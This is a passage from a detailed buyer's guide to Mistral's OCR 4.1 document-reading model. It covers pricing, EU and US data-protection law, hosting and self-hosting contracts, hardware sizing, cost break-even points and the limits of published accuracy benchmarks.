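The quotation omits the other products' names and prices, the number of documents, the accuracy that all of them reached, and which of Mistral's prices Rogo used. If Rogo used the standard price of $4 per 1,000 pages, the other products cost about $32 per 1,000 pages. If it used the batch price, they cost about $16. "Agentic" suggests tools in which a language model works through a page in several steps, which is likely to be among the more expensive ways to read a document. A company that now uses a conventional OCR service for invoices therefore has no reason to expect the same saving.

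Rogo does not mention the cost of human review either. If the accuracy really was equivalent, clerks would have about the same amount to correct with either product. If review costs $10 per 1,000 pages, as in the 2% example, switching from a $32 parser to OCR 4 at the standard price would cut the total by two-thirds, from $42 to $14. That is still a large saving, but it depends on an accuracy result that Mistral and Rogo have not published.

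## Choosing a hosting arrangement that meets European data rules

A customer that buys OCR 4.1 from Mistral at the $2 batch price cannot choose where Mistral processes the pages. A hospital or a bank has to know the location, though it hardly matters for an archive of old newspapers. Mistral AI's launch post, *Mistral OCR 4*, recommends self-hosting to organisations with "data-sovereignty requirements" but does not explain what those are.

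"Sovereignty" covers four matters that a buyer has to check separately: where the pages are processed, which country's courts can demand them, who operates the system, and who can cut off access to it. Data residency concerns only the location. Suppose an insurer in Lyon sends its accident reports to a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam. The reports stay in the EU, but an American company operates the service, an American judge can order that company to produce them, and the US government could forbid it to serve the insurer. The insurer would avoid most of these problems by running the system on its own server, though it would still need a licence from Mistral.

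### Which rules are binding

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation | Binding EU law | Organisations that handle personal data |
| CLOUD Act | Binding US law | Cloud and communications providers within reach of US courts |
| DORA, the EU's digital resilience regulation | Binding EU law | Banks, insurers and other financial firms |
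| Cloud Sovereignty Framework | Purchasing criteria | Bidders for public contracts that use it |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposal | Nobody yet |

The GDPR applies to personal data, which most business paperwork contains. An invoice from a large company may contain none, but a contact's name or a self-employed plumber's bank account number counts. The regulation restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but it does not require companies to keep the data in the EU. Remote access can also count as a transfer, for example when a supplier's engineer in California opens a file stored in Dublin.

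To transfer personal data outside the European Economic Area lawfully, a company can usually rely on an adequacy decision or standard contractual clauses. An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, the company can sign standard contractual clauses, which the Commission drafted to bind the recipient to European obligations. Unlawful transfers can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

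The legal basis for transfers to the United States has been unstable. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two adequacy decisions, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. The 2020 judgment (*Schrems II*) let the standard clauses stand but required companies to check whether the destination country's laws undermine them. The next decision, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, covers American companies that have certified under it. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought the case, appealed. A buyer whose supplier relies on the framework should check that it is still in force when signing the contract, and include the standard clauses as a fallback.

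National rules can be stricter. In France, for instance, a company that hosts patient records for a hospital needs a special certificate.

### American court orders

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" when US investigators present a valid warrant or order, even if the data is stored in Europe. French providers are not automatically exempt, because US courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do enough business in the United States.

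Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order does not in itself justify handing over personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A provider that receives an American warrant for European data may therefore have to break one law or the other. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that it would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

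US authorities need a legal order for particular data before they can access it on European servers. An investigator is unlikely to want a stationery supplier's invoices, but might well want the files of a law firm that defends a company against US charges.

### What banks need in their contracts

Under DORA, which has applied since January 2025, banks may use foreign suppliers but remain responsible for the risks. A bank's contract for an IT service must name the countries where the supplier and its subcontractors provide the service and process data, and the supplier must tell the bank before changing any of these locations. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it.

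In November 2025 European supervisors put the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on DORA's list of critical suppliers, which they oversee directly. DORA does not exclude American clouds. A bank that uses OCR to read customers' identity documents has to decide whether this counts as a "critical or important function" under DORA. If it does, Mistral's standard contract probably falls short, because it allows only one on-site audit a year, after 90 days' notice, by an auditor whom both sides choose.

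### Sovereignty criteria for public buyers

The European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for one of its own cloud tenders. The Commission uses it to rate bidders from 0 to 4 on eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, control over data, day-to-day operation and supply chain. A supplier with a low score may lose the contract, but a low score is not a breach of the law. Private companies can use the same criteria as a questionnaire for their suppliers.

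In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, which would put sovereignty requirements into law. Its framework of four "Union assurance levels" would apply to most cloud providers selling to the public sector, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree on the text. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still classed it as legislation in progress and recorded objections, mostly from outside the EU, that the proposal is discriminatory.

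Forecasts of its effect differ widely. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that the CLOUD Act legally prevents any US provider from meeting the standards. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), think the proposed act is more likely to preserve the status quo. They argue that the Commission presents dependence on foreign clouds as a question of sovereignty but regulates it as an information-security risk. Their view deserves more weight because they worked through the relevant part of the proposal, and because a provider excluded from the highest level might still qualify for a lower one. Either forecast could still be wrong, since the text is not final.

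The proposed procurement framework for public bodies would place no new duties on a private insurer, but WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026) advises companies to treat the framework as an early sign of what customers will ask of their suppliers. A software firm that processes forms for town halls has more reason to pay attention, because its customers are public bodies.

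### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order amounted to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in an analysis summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, this was the first time the US had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Earlier controls applied almost entirely to chips.

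About two weeks later, the department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that both models were back on 1 July. Most customers had been without them for almost three weeks.

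The order's legal basis is disputed. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes doubts about whether the US has any power to dictate who may use an AI system. A customer still loses access on the first day and may wait months for a court to rule. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI.

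The same order against OCR 4.1 is unlikely, because Mistral is French and the Center for American Progress traces the dispute to Mythos's hacking abilities, which a small document reader does not have. But a government can also act against a particular customer. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. This case is the closer precedent for a European public body that uses an American cloud, because such sanctions apply whatever software the customer runs there.

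### Four arrangements compared

| | Mistral's global endpoint | Mistral's EU endpoint | Microsoft Foundry or Amazon SageMaker | Customer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of processing | No commitment | EU and EFTA countries, with limited transfers elsewhere | A region the customer selects, if the service fixes one | Wherever the customer puts them |
| Courts that can demand data | French; also US, through American subcontractors and possibly Mistral itself | The same | European and US | Those with power over the customer |
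| Operator | Mistral, partly on rented Google computers | Mistral, possibly also on rented computers | Microsoft on Foundry; the customer on SageMaker, using Amazon's computers | The customer |
| Who can cut it off | Mistral, or the US government through a subcontractor | The same | The US government through Microsoft or Amazon; also Mistral | Mistral, by ending the licence |

Every hosting arrangement involves some outside control. Even a company in Warsaw or Madrid that runs the model on its own servers depends on Mistral, a foreign supplier, though one subject to EU law.

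### Mistral's global and EU endpoints

The global endpoint is the default address to which a customer's software sends requests. For these requests, Mistral "does not commit to a specific inference location", inference being the step in which the model reads the page. Mistral AI's help-centre article *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?* says that the company hosts data in the EU by default, but Mistral may store files in Ireland and still send a page to another country to be read. The article also mentions temporary transfers outside the EU for some features, so a buyer who needs EU processing should not rely on the article.

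Mistral charges 10% extra for the EU endpoint, which comes with a firmer commitment to use data centres in the EU and European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries. EFTA includes Switzerland, which is outside the EEA but has an adequacy decision. Processing data there causes no difficulty under the GDPR, but it could under a contract that requires processing inside the EU.

The commitment has exceptions. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) allows "limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors" outside the region and refers customers to the company's online Trust Center for details. Mistral may also handle account settings, API keys, billing and usage statistics elsewhere. These contain no scanned invoices, but account data can include employees' names.

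As of September 2026, the regional endpoints still lacked batch mode and the Files API, which is used to upload documents in advance. Without batch mode, the $2 price is unavailable. Without the Files API, developers have to either put the document inside the request, which makes the document about a third larger, or give Mistral a web address to fetch it from. A hospital will not want patient forms at a public address, so in practice it has to send them inside the request.

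Mistral warns that its regional guarantee does not cover a workload that depends on an unsupported feature. If a developer uploads files through the global endpoint, perhaps because a code sample does so, those files may lose the protection even if the rest of the software uses the EU endpoint. The developer's company can prevent such mistakes by blocking the global endpoint in its network settings.

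OCR 4.1 is very probably available on the EU endpoint, since the reseller Opper offers it through Mistral's EU service. Opper also says the data stays in the EU, which is more than Mistral promises. Available models differ by region, and Mistral advises customers to request the current list from the endpoint. A developer can check the list for "mistral-ocr-4-1" in a minute. Document AI customers should also send a complete test request, because the product's second model has to be available there too.

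Mistral suggests keeping a log for audits that records the endpoint's address, the model, the time and the request number. A company can use this log to prove where it sent each page, but it must rely on Mistral's statement about where the page was processed.

Data retention is a separate setting. Mistral keeps API inputs and results for 30 days, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a profile in a directory of European software. With zero data retention switched on, eligible documents and results are not kept after processing, which leaves far less for a court to demand later. A company with sensitive documents may need both zero data retention and the EU endpoint.

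### Mistral's American subcontractors

Europe Alternatives' profile of Mistral, last checked in May 2026, lists eight American subcontractors and other suppliers: Google, Cloudflare, Netlify, Vercel, Vanta, Twilio, HubSpot and Sentry. The directory inferred several of these from technical traces on Mistral's websites; Mistral keeps the official list in its Trust Center. Most of the eight have no obvious reason to handle customers' documents. For example, Vercel and Netlify serve the marketing site, and HubSpot handles its forms.

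According to the profile, Google Cloud supplied most of the computing power for Mistral's API, by default from Ireland, so a page sent to the French company could be processed on an American company's computers. Mistral has been adding its own data centres, which should reduce this dependence, but American companies can be involved there too. Some of its equipment is on a Paris campus of Digital Realty, a US data-centre company, according to MSP Channel's *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*. A data-centre landlord controls the electricity supply but does not normally have access to its tenants' data.

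Mistral also has a subsidiary in California. Europe Alternatives concludes that US law applies directly to the subsidiary, for data it controls, and only indirectly to the French parent. Mistral's privacy policy names the French company as responsible for customers' data, which limits what the subsidiary holds. Mistral is therefore less exposed to US legal orders than Microsoft, but it is not immune.

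Mistral's subcontractors and their locations can change. *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* (Schneider, 2025) found that in February 2025 Mistral added the United States to the places where Google could process personal data for it, which until then had been only Ireland. The same revision replaced Mistral's promise to notify customers of "any changes" with a promise to notify them only when it adds or replaces a subcontractor. Under the new wording, Mistral would not have to notify customers of a new location for an existing subcontractor such as Google. DORA requires advance notice of new locations, so a bank cannot accept this arrangement.

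Under Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (March 2026 version), which governs personal data, the customer also agrees in advance to transfers to any country with an adequacy decision, and to other countries under the standard clauses or similar safeguards. The customer gives general consent to new subcontractors but has ten days to object to each one, on data-protection grounds only. If the two sides find no solution, Mistral may end the contract or the affected service, so a customer that objects to an American subcontractor could lose its OCR.

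The addendum's description of the data lists "None" under "special categories of personal data", a legal term that includes health data. A hospital that sends patient forms to the API therefore needs a contract that covers them. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded four revisions to the addendum from 27 July, so customers should check each of these points in the version they sign.

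### Microsoft and Amazon

On Microsoft Foundry, the catalogue of AI models in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs the model and is the customer's contact. Microsoft's *mistral document ai 2512*, the entry for an earlier version, promises a service with "no third-party dependencies". Where data is processed depends on the type of deployment. Microsoft offers some models as global deployments, which may use any of its regions, and some as deployments confined to an EU zone. A buyer has to check which types are available for this model, and also which version is on sale, because the catalogue entry on Microsoft Azure in July was for OCR 4.0.

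With Amazon SageMaker, the customer picks a region, such as Frankfurt, and rents computers there to run the model within its own Amazon account. This gives the customer more control than Foundry does, but also more work.

In both cases, under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), Mistral has no access to customers' data unless a support request contains some, and it does not train models on that data. Mistral must give six months' notice before it discontinues a product, which is longer than OCR 4.0 lasted on Mistral's own API. But it can suspend a customer immediately if the law requires it, and the customer's rights end automatically if Mistral's agreement with the cloud provider ends. A dispute between Mistral and Microsoft could therefore leave a customer without the model. Microsoft advertises "a single license", so the buyer should ask whether Mistral's terms apply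 to its purchase.

### The customer's own servers

Self-hosting is the best option for location and operation, because the pages need never leave the customer's building and no outside company has to handle them. Courts can still demand documents from the customer, however. For example, a French bank with a branch in New York may receive an American court order wherever its servers are.

Mistral still owns the model. Its March terms for use on customers' infrastructure (Mistral AI, 2026) require a customer with a page limit to report its page count every quarter. Mistral may audit compliance once a year, with ten business days' notice, and the customer must give the auditor access to its premises and computer systems. A hospital or ministry that chose self-hosting to keep outsiders away from its files should negotiate what an auditor may see.

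Mistral can end a customer's right to use the self-hosted software, though it can't stop the software as quickly as it can close an API account. A customer that bought its copy through a partner must destroy the copy within seven days of the contract ending and certify that it has done so. An open-weight model under a permanent licence would avoid this risk, but Mistral does not offer OCR 4.1 in that form.

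### When an American cloud is good enough

Many companies already keep their email, contracts and accounts in Microsoft's or Amazon's European data centres. If such a company sends its invoices to a French provider for OCR, an American warrant served on Microsoft or Amazon will still cover the originals. The second provider adds very little protection, costs money and has to be supervised. For ordinary business documents, an EU cloud region, a sound contract and encryption may well be enough.

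French case law gives this argument some support. In March 2021 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, refused to suspend the use of the booking platform Doctolib for Covid vaccinations. Doctolib kept the data with a Luxembourg subsidiary of Amazon, on servers in France and Germany. The court accepted that American authorities might request access but found the protection sufficient. Amazon had committed to challenging such requests, a third party in France held the encryption keys, and the data did not include patients' medical reasons for being eligible.

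Encryption with customer-held keys protects stored scans, but an OCR model can't read an encrypted page. The page has to be readable during processing, when the service's operator could in principle copy it. Short retention helps, because a provider that has already deleted the pages can't hand them over if it is served with an order a month later.

The German firm Gosign applies the argument to people with a professional duty of secrecy, such as lawyers. It supplies Mistral OCR through Google's cloud, with a commitment to process data in the EU and a secrecy agreement signed by Google under section 203 of the German Criminal Code. Gosign, which sells this arrangement, openly acknowledges its limits. The data remains exposed to the CLOUD Act, and the OCR service receives complete files because software has to read a scan before names in it can be blacked out. The EU commitment also depends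 on blocking Google's global endpoint. On the same page, Gosign writes that processing "takes place in a third country", which is hard to reconcile with that commitment, so a law firm should get the location clarified in writing.

The choice of hosting can vary with the type of document. A publisher can send old catalogues through Mistral's global endpoint at the batch price. Supplier invoices contain little that a foreign investigator would want, so the EU endpoint or an EU region of an American cloud should be enough. Patient records, defence contracts and the files of a company under US investigation are the strongest candidates for processing on the customer's own servers.

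The danger of being cut off is easier to manage with OCR than with most software. A customer relationship system holds years of data that a company must move before switching, whereas an OCR model takes in a page and returns text. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025, and Mistral's hosted-service terms now cover the switching process and the data that customers can export, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* (2026). An accounts department that keeps its original scans and has already tested a second OCR product could be working again within days, provided the second product does not run in the same American company's cloud as the first.

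## Running the model on your own servers

Mistral AI sells self-hosting only to enterprise customers, who have to contact its sales team, so a hospital that wants to read patient forms on its own servers can't just download OCR 4.1. Customers run the model from a single container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs. Mistral made this offer when it launched version 4.0, so buyers should check that their quote names 4.1.

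The public information covers little more than that:

| What a buyer needs to know | What Mistral has published |
|---|---|
| Form of delivery | A single container |
| Licence terms | General terms for all its products on customers' servers |
| Licence price | Nothing |
| Hardware | Only that the model is "compact" |
| Speed | Only that it suits high volumes |
| Installation guide | None for OCR 4 |
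| Support period for each version | Nothing for copies bought directly |

Mistral's general documentation does not list self-hosting as an option for commercial models such as OCR 4. According to Mistral AI's *Deployment*, customers can run open-weight models on their own hardware, while commercial models are available through cloud providers or Mistral Compute, the company's own infrastructure.

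Other companies publish more deployment information than Mistral does. The Indian developer Sarvam AI sells a document-reading model with three billion parameters. Its guide, *Deploy Sarvam Vision*, explains how to install the model on Amazon's cloud and includes a complete example program. The model's AWS Marketplace listing recommends a server type and states the licence price. Mistral could presumably publish the same information, but its buyers have to get it from a salesperson.

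### The contract

Mistral does not publish the weights (trained parameters) of OCR 4. Self-hosting customers receive a copy, because the container needs the weights to read documents, but they hold it under restrictions. Mistral's terms for customers who buy through a cloud provider or reseller require them to keep the weights confidential and forbid them from trying to discover the model's source code or components. Mistral also watermarks each of these customers' copies so that it can trace a leak.

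A hospital can therefore measure how often the model misreads drug names, but it may not reverse-engineer the model to find out why. The same terms forbid "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing", which could rule out the routine security scans that many IT departments run on new software. A bank or hospital should get written permission for its security tests before signing.

Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) normally require the company to answer within 14 days when a customer asks for details of a general-purpose model's abilities and limits that the customer needs to comply with AI law. Mistral decides which of its products this rule covers, and it can withhold trade secrets.

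When the contract ends, the customer keeps its own software and the text and data it has extracted, but loses the model. The seven-day deadline for destroying copies bought through a partner also covers any version the customer has adapted, so a hospital that spent months training the model on its admission forms would lose that version too.

Buying through a reseller has some advantages:

| | Bought from Mistral | Bought through a reseller |
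|---|---|---|
| Notice of an audit | 10 business days | 30 business days |
| Auditor | Mistral or a firm it chooses | An independent firm bound to secrecy |
| Promise of quality | None ("as is") | The product will largely match its documentation |
| Usual limit on compensation | Payments in the previous 12 months | The same |

The "as is" clause comes from Mistral's general terms for businesses, which ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* quotes. Those terms also make all payments non-refundable, so customers should test the container on their own documents before paying for a year.

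Mistral gives advice on configuring the servers, but its March terms make the customer solely responsible for the configuration and for fixing problems with its own infrastructure. Mistral accepts no liability for interruptions or lost data on that infrastructure. A customer that wants prompt help when the system fails needs a support agreement with response times in its order form.

The order form should also fix which terms apply. The March terms let a customer object to a harmful change and stay on the old terms for up to 12 months. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral removed a similar right from its general business terms on 25 September 2026, and customers who object to a change must now, in most cases, stop using the product before the change takes effect. A hospital cannot replace its document system in a few weeks, so its contract should include the right in the March terms.

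### Sizing the hardware

The busiest hour determines how much hardware a company needs. A million pages a month is about 0.4 pages a second if they arrive evenly around the clock, but 1.3 a second if they all arrive during ten-hour working days. An organisation with both urgent forms and an old archive can process the archive at night on the same machine.

Mistral has not published OCR 4's speed in pages per second on any hardware, so customers have to measure it in a trial with their own mix of pages. If OCR 4 generates text one token at a time, as models of its type do, a dense table will take longer than a short letter, and a test with only letters would overstate the server's speed.

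OCR 4 probably does not need a large machine. AWS Marketplace recommends a server with one graphics processor (GPU) for batch work with Sarvam's model. OCR 4 may need more or less, since Mistral has not said how many parameters it has. A hospital that depends on the system should buy a second server in case the first one fails.

### Installation and network isolation

The IT department copies the container to an internal store, confirms that the file is the one Mistral supplied, and starts it on a server with a suitable GPU. The department should then send a few hundred non-confidential pages, such as published brochures, to both the container and Mistral's API. If the results differ, the accuracy measured on the API may not hold for the company's own copy. The test also shows whether the container supports the same options as the API, including blocks and confidence scores. Mistral does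 not specify this on its public pages.

The firewall should block every outgoing connection from the server. Scans arrive and results return over the company's internal network, so reading a page requires no internet access. Administrators should watch for blocked connection attempts over the first few days and ask Mistral to explain any they find.

Some connection attempts may be licence checks. If the container stops working when it cannot reach Mistral, the customer needs an offline licence or a narrow firewall exception. Other attempts may carry usage statistics. Mistral AI's March terms allow the company to compile anonymised or aggregated data about customers' use of its products, including billing and performance figures, but do not explain how this data would get from a customer's server to Mistral. The contract should state whether the container sends any data.

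### Keeping Document AI in the building

Document AI also needs a second model, which was Mistral Small 4 at launch. If a hospital runs only the OCR container and uses Mistral's API for the second step, it keeps the scan on its own servers but still sends Mistral the text, including the patient's name and diagnosis.

Mistral AI recommends self-hosting under plain extraction but does not mention it under Document AI. The container is unlikely to include the second model, Mistral Small 4, which is not compact. Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, puts it at 119 billion parameters and about 111 GB of GPU memory, or two Nvidia A100 GPUs. The memory figure is a community estimate for the weights alone, because Mistral does not publish such figures.

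The customer can still run the second step itself. Mistral Small 4 is an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence, as AccuWeb Hosting notes, so the customer needs no permission from Mistral to run it. A developer would have to write a program to pass the OCR text and the list of fields to the model. A smaller model may be enough for the seven values on a stationery invoice. According to the same page, the 14-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3, another open-weight Mistral model, fits into 24 GB of memory, which a single GPU can provide.

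Mistral may also sell the whole system for in-house use. In *Self-Deployment*, Mistral AI invites enterprises to ask about a self-hosted version of AI Studio, its developer platform. The Decoder's *Mistral's Document AI extracts text from documents and notes with high accuracy* said an earlier version of Document AI could run on a customer's premises or in a private cloud. A buyer should ask whether the current version can too. The buyer can check by disconnecting the server from the internet and sending it a scan with a list of fields. If the filled-in fields come back, the second model is running in-house.

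Saving money is a poor reason to host the second model, Mistral Small 4, yourself. In *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs*, Spheron calculates that self-hosting it usually costs more per token than using Mistral's API. This calculation is more believable because Spheron sells GPU capacity and would benefit if self-hosting were cheaper.

### Logs

A company that runs the model itself also has to keep its own record of what it processed. For each document, the log should include a reference number, the time, the container version, the number of pages, the lowest confidence score and the name of anyone who corrected the result. It should leave out the document's text. At a hospital, for example, a log that included the text would become a second archive of patient records that the hospital has to protect and eventually delete.

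If its licence limits the number of pages, the company also needs the page counts for its quarterly reports to Mistral. Mistral's March terms list reporting dates such as 31 January and 30 April but also set a deadline of five days after the quarter ends, so the order form needs to specify which applies. If an audit finds unauthorised use, Mistral can charge the fees the customer should have paid, and a customer in breach also pays for the audit.

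The company should also keep a record of who can copy the container. It must tell Mistral immediately if it suspects an outsider has gained access to the product or its weights, and pay for the steps Mistral reasonably requests to limit the damage.

### Updates, and the retirement of OCR 4.0

On 29 September 2026, Mistral AI gave API customers one day's notice that it would retire OCR 4.0. Requests that name a retired version return an error. Yet Mistral advises anyone who wants precise control to name an exact version, according to its lifecycle policy.

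The same policy sets a notice period of six months for generally available models and one month for previews. OCR 4.0 had carried the name "mistral-ocr-latest", which the policy reserves for generally available models, so its users could have expected it to last until the end of March 2027. The policy page is undated and may be newer than the launch of 4.0, but one day's notice is shorter than either period. Older versions have lasted longer. Mistral AI's *OCR 2* (2025) gives 27 February 2026 as that model's deprecation date, when the company announced its retirement, and still lists it as deprecated rather than retired.

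The lifecycle policy covers Mistral's hosted API. A bank running its own copy of 4.0 could have kept using it on 1 October, if its licence was still valid, and switched to 4.1 after finishing its tests. For an organisation that has to validate its software, being able to choose when to upgrade may be worth more than any saving per page.

In return, the bank takes over work that Mistral does for API customers, including patching the operating system and GPU drivers. The container also needs security updates, because it opens files from strangers, and attackers have long used malformed PDFs to break into the programs that read them. The bank cannot safely patch a sealed container itself, so it depends on Mistral for an updated version.

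The contract should state how quickly Mistral will deliver security fixes and how long each version will receive them. It should also provide for fixes that leave the model unchanged. If a fix comes only with a new model, the bank must either run software with a known weakness or rush to retest all its document types.

Retesting takes less time if the bank keeps the old container and a set of approved documents. Suppose it runs 2,000 old invoices through both versions and 40 totals differ. A clerk can check those 40 against the scans in under an hour. The bank can then move one type of document at a time to the new version and go back to the old one if something goes wrong.

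A self-hosted model can remain usable after technical support for it ends. GitLab's *[Release Note] Deprecation of Early Mistral Models* explains that from GitLab 18.5, customers who host certain early Mistral models themselves may continue to use them but no longer get technical help from GitLab.

### A fallback

If both servers fail, most paperwork can wait in a queue for a day. For urgent documents, the quickest substitute is Mistral's hosted API, but using it sends Mistral pages that the company meant to keep on its own servers. The company should decide beforehand which types of document may go there, because staff with a growing backlog will otherwise be tempted to send everything.

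Patient records need an on-site fallback, which could be an open-weight model or, for small volumes, a clerk who types in the data. The company will need the same fallback if its contract with Mistral ends. Seven days is too short to choose and test a replacement, so a large customer should negotiate a transition period of several months.

### The European Patent Office project

The best-documented large Mistral OCR system belongs to the European Patent Office (EPO). According to Mistral AI, a three-month trial there produced a one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on more than 150,000 PDFs from 50,000 patents.

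The office needed its results in ST36, an XML format for patent documents that labels parts such as the claims and the description. The team built programs that convert the model's Markdown into HTML and then into ST36. Angel Aledo Lopez, the office's chief operating and technology officer, said that complying with this format was a main requirement, along with reliable reading of tables, formulas and figures at high volume. A company feeding OCR results into an old accounting system may face similar conversion work, which the model's price per page does not cover.

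Mistral says the character error rate is below 1%. A 1% rate would mean 30 wrong characters on a page of 3,000. That may not matter much for a search through old patents, but one wrong character can change a chemical formula. Mistral does not say how far below 1% the rate is or where the errors fall.

The EPO reported "significantly higher extraction accuracy" in its announcement of 11 March 2026 but gave no number. The project, which predates OCR 4, is evidence that Mistral can adapt a small model to difficult documents, but it does not show how well the standard container performs.

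It is also unclear whether the system runs on the office's premises. Mistral AI calls it "ready for on-premises deployment", which describes what the software can do. The EPO wrote that the two organisations had developed and deployed it in Europe and connected it to the office's systems, and *EPO adopts cutting-edge AI solution developed in Europe* uses similar words. These descriptions would also fit a system hosted in a European cloud. A buyer looking for a reference customer that hosts Mistral OCR itself could ask the office.

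### When self-hosting is cheaper

Suppose that the licence, servers and staff for self-hosting cost $150,000 a year. Dividing this by Mistral's price per page gives the volume at which self-hosting and the API cost the same:

| API price per 1,000 pages | Break-even per year | Break-even per month |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (batch mode) | 75 million pages | 6.25 million |
| $4.00 (standard) | 37.5 million pages | 3.1 million |
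| $4.40 (EU endpoint) | 34.1 million pages | 2.8 million |

The last row is the fairest comparison for an organisation that must keep its data in the EU, because the EU endpoint has no batch mode. An insurer with a million pages a month is far below every break-even point. It would pay $52,800 a year through the EU endpoint, so self-hosting would cost it $97,200 more. An accounts department with 10,000 invoices a month would never recover the cost of self-hosting.

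The $150,000 is an assumption, since Mistral does not publish its licence price, but Sarvam's prices suggest it is realistic. AWS Marketplace lists the licence for Sarvam's model at $5 per server-hour in batch mode, or $43,800 for a year of continuous use. Holori's *ml.g6.4xlarge* (2026) lists the rental price of the recommended server in Virginia as $1.654 an hour, or about $14,500 a year. Two such servers with licences would cost about $117,000 a year, leaving $33,000 for staff. That would pay for only part of an engineer's time, and many companies would need more of an engineer's time than that.

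The calculation also assumes the cost stays the same at any volume. At 75 million pages a year, the servers would have to read 2.4 pages every second without a break. If two servers cannot do that, the company has to buy more, and the break-even point rises.

A licence charged by the page would change the result again. Suppose servers and staff cost $90,000 a year and Mistral charges $1 per 1,000 pages for the licence. Before those fixed costs, the company would save $3 per 1,000 pages compared with the standard API price and $1 compared with batch mode. It would therefore break even at 30 million pages a year against the standard price and 90 million against batch mode. If the licence cost $2 per 1,000 pages, self-hosting could never be cheaper than batch mode.

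The patent office's system would far exceed these volumes if it ran at full speed. At the 400,000 pages a day that Mistral reports, it would process about 146 million pages a year, which would cost $584,000 at the standard API price or $292,000 in batch mode. Spread over that many pages, $150,000 is about $1.03 per 1,000 pages.

But 400,000 pages a day is probably the system's capacity, not its normal workload. The EPO handles around 200,000 patent applications a year, so 146 million pages a year would mean 730 pages per application. Mistral AI writes that the office processes "millions of pages" annually. Processing older scanned publications could use the full capacity for a while, but if the regular workload were 20 million pages a year, the standard API would cost $80,000, little more than half the assumed cost of self-hosting.

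## Testing accuracy before relying on it

Mistral published four accuracy results when it launched OCR 4 in June 2026. All of them describe version 4.0, not the current 4.1.

| Test | OCR 4's result | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison with rival products | Preferred 72% of the time on average | More than 600, in over 12 languages |
| olmOCR-bench | 85.20 | Public benchmark |
| OmniDocBench | 93.07 | Public benchmark |
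| Crawl Multilingual | 0.98 | Mistral's internal set |

Mistral AI reports that OCR 4 came first in all eight language groups of its internal test, with the widest lead in languages such as Georgian and Tamil. This result is harder to use than the others because the company does not say what the 0.98 score measures, and nobody outside it can repeat the test. It gives a firm with Georgian contracts a reason to try the model, but little basis for relying on it.

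Mistral also ran the rival products itself to get their benchmark scores. If it did not turn on a useful setting in a product, that product scored lower than it would for a customer who knew it well.

### What a win rate leaves out

For the blind comparison, Mistral got documents from outside vendors to represent real business use. Independent annotators compared OCR 4's output with a rival's for each document, without knowing which product had produced each output. Using human annotators avoids some faults of automatic scoring, because a person can see that two differently formatted tables contain the same figures.

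People can also judge which errors do damage. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) asked readers to choose between two transcriptions of the same line. It used pairs on which a plain count of wrong characters disagreed with a measure that weights each error by how badly it misleads. Readers agreed with the weighted measure on 71% of the English pairs and 78% of the Chinese ones. However, they could see the correct text and had only one line to check. An annotator comparing two versions of a full invoice may well prefer the neater table and overlook a 3 that should be an 8.

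A win rate doesn't measure how many errors a product makes. Suppose annotators compare OCR 4 with a rival on 100 invoices. They prefer OCR 4 on 72 of them because its tables are neater, although both products read every amount correctly. They prefer the rival on the other 28 because OCR 4 got the total wrong. An accounts department would be better off with the rival, despite OCR 4's 72% win rate, because correct totals matter more to it than neat tables.

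The 72% win rate is also an average over several rivals. It could combine 90% against a weak product with 54% against a strong one, so the rate against the buyer's current product is more useful. The margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points either way with 600 documents, and about 12 points for a single language with 50 documents.

### How the two public benchmarks keep score

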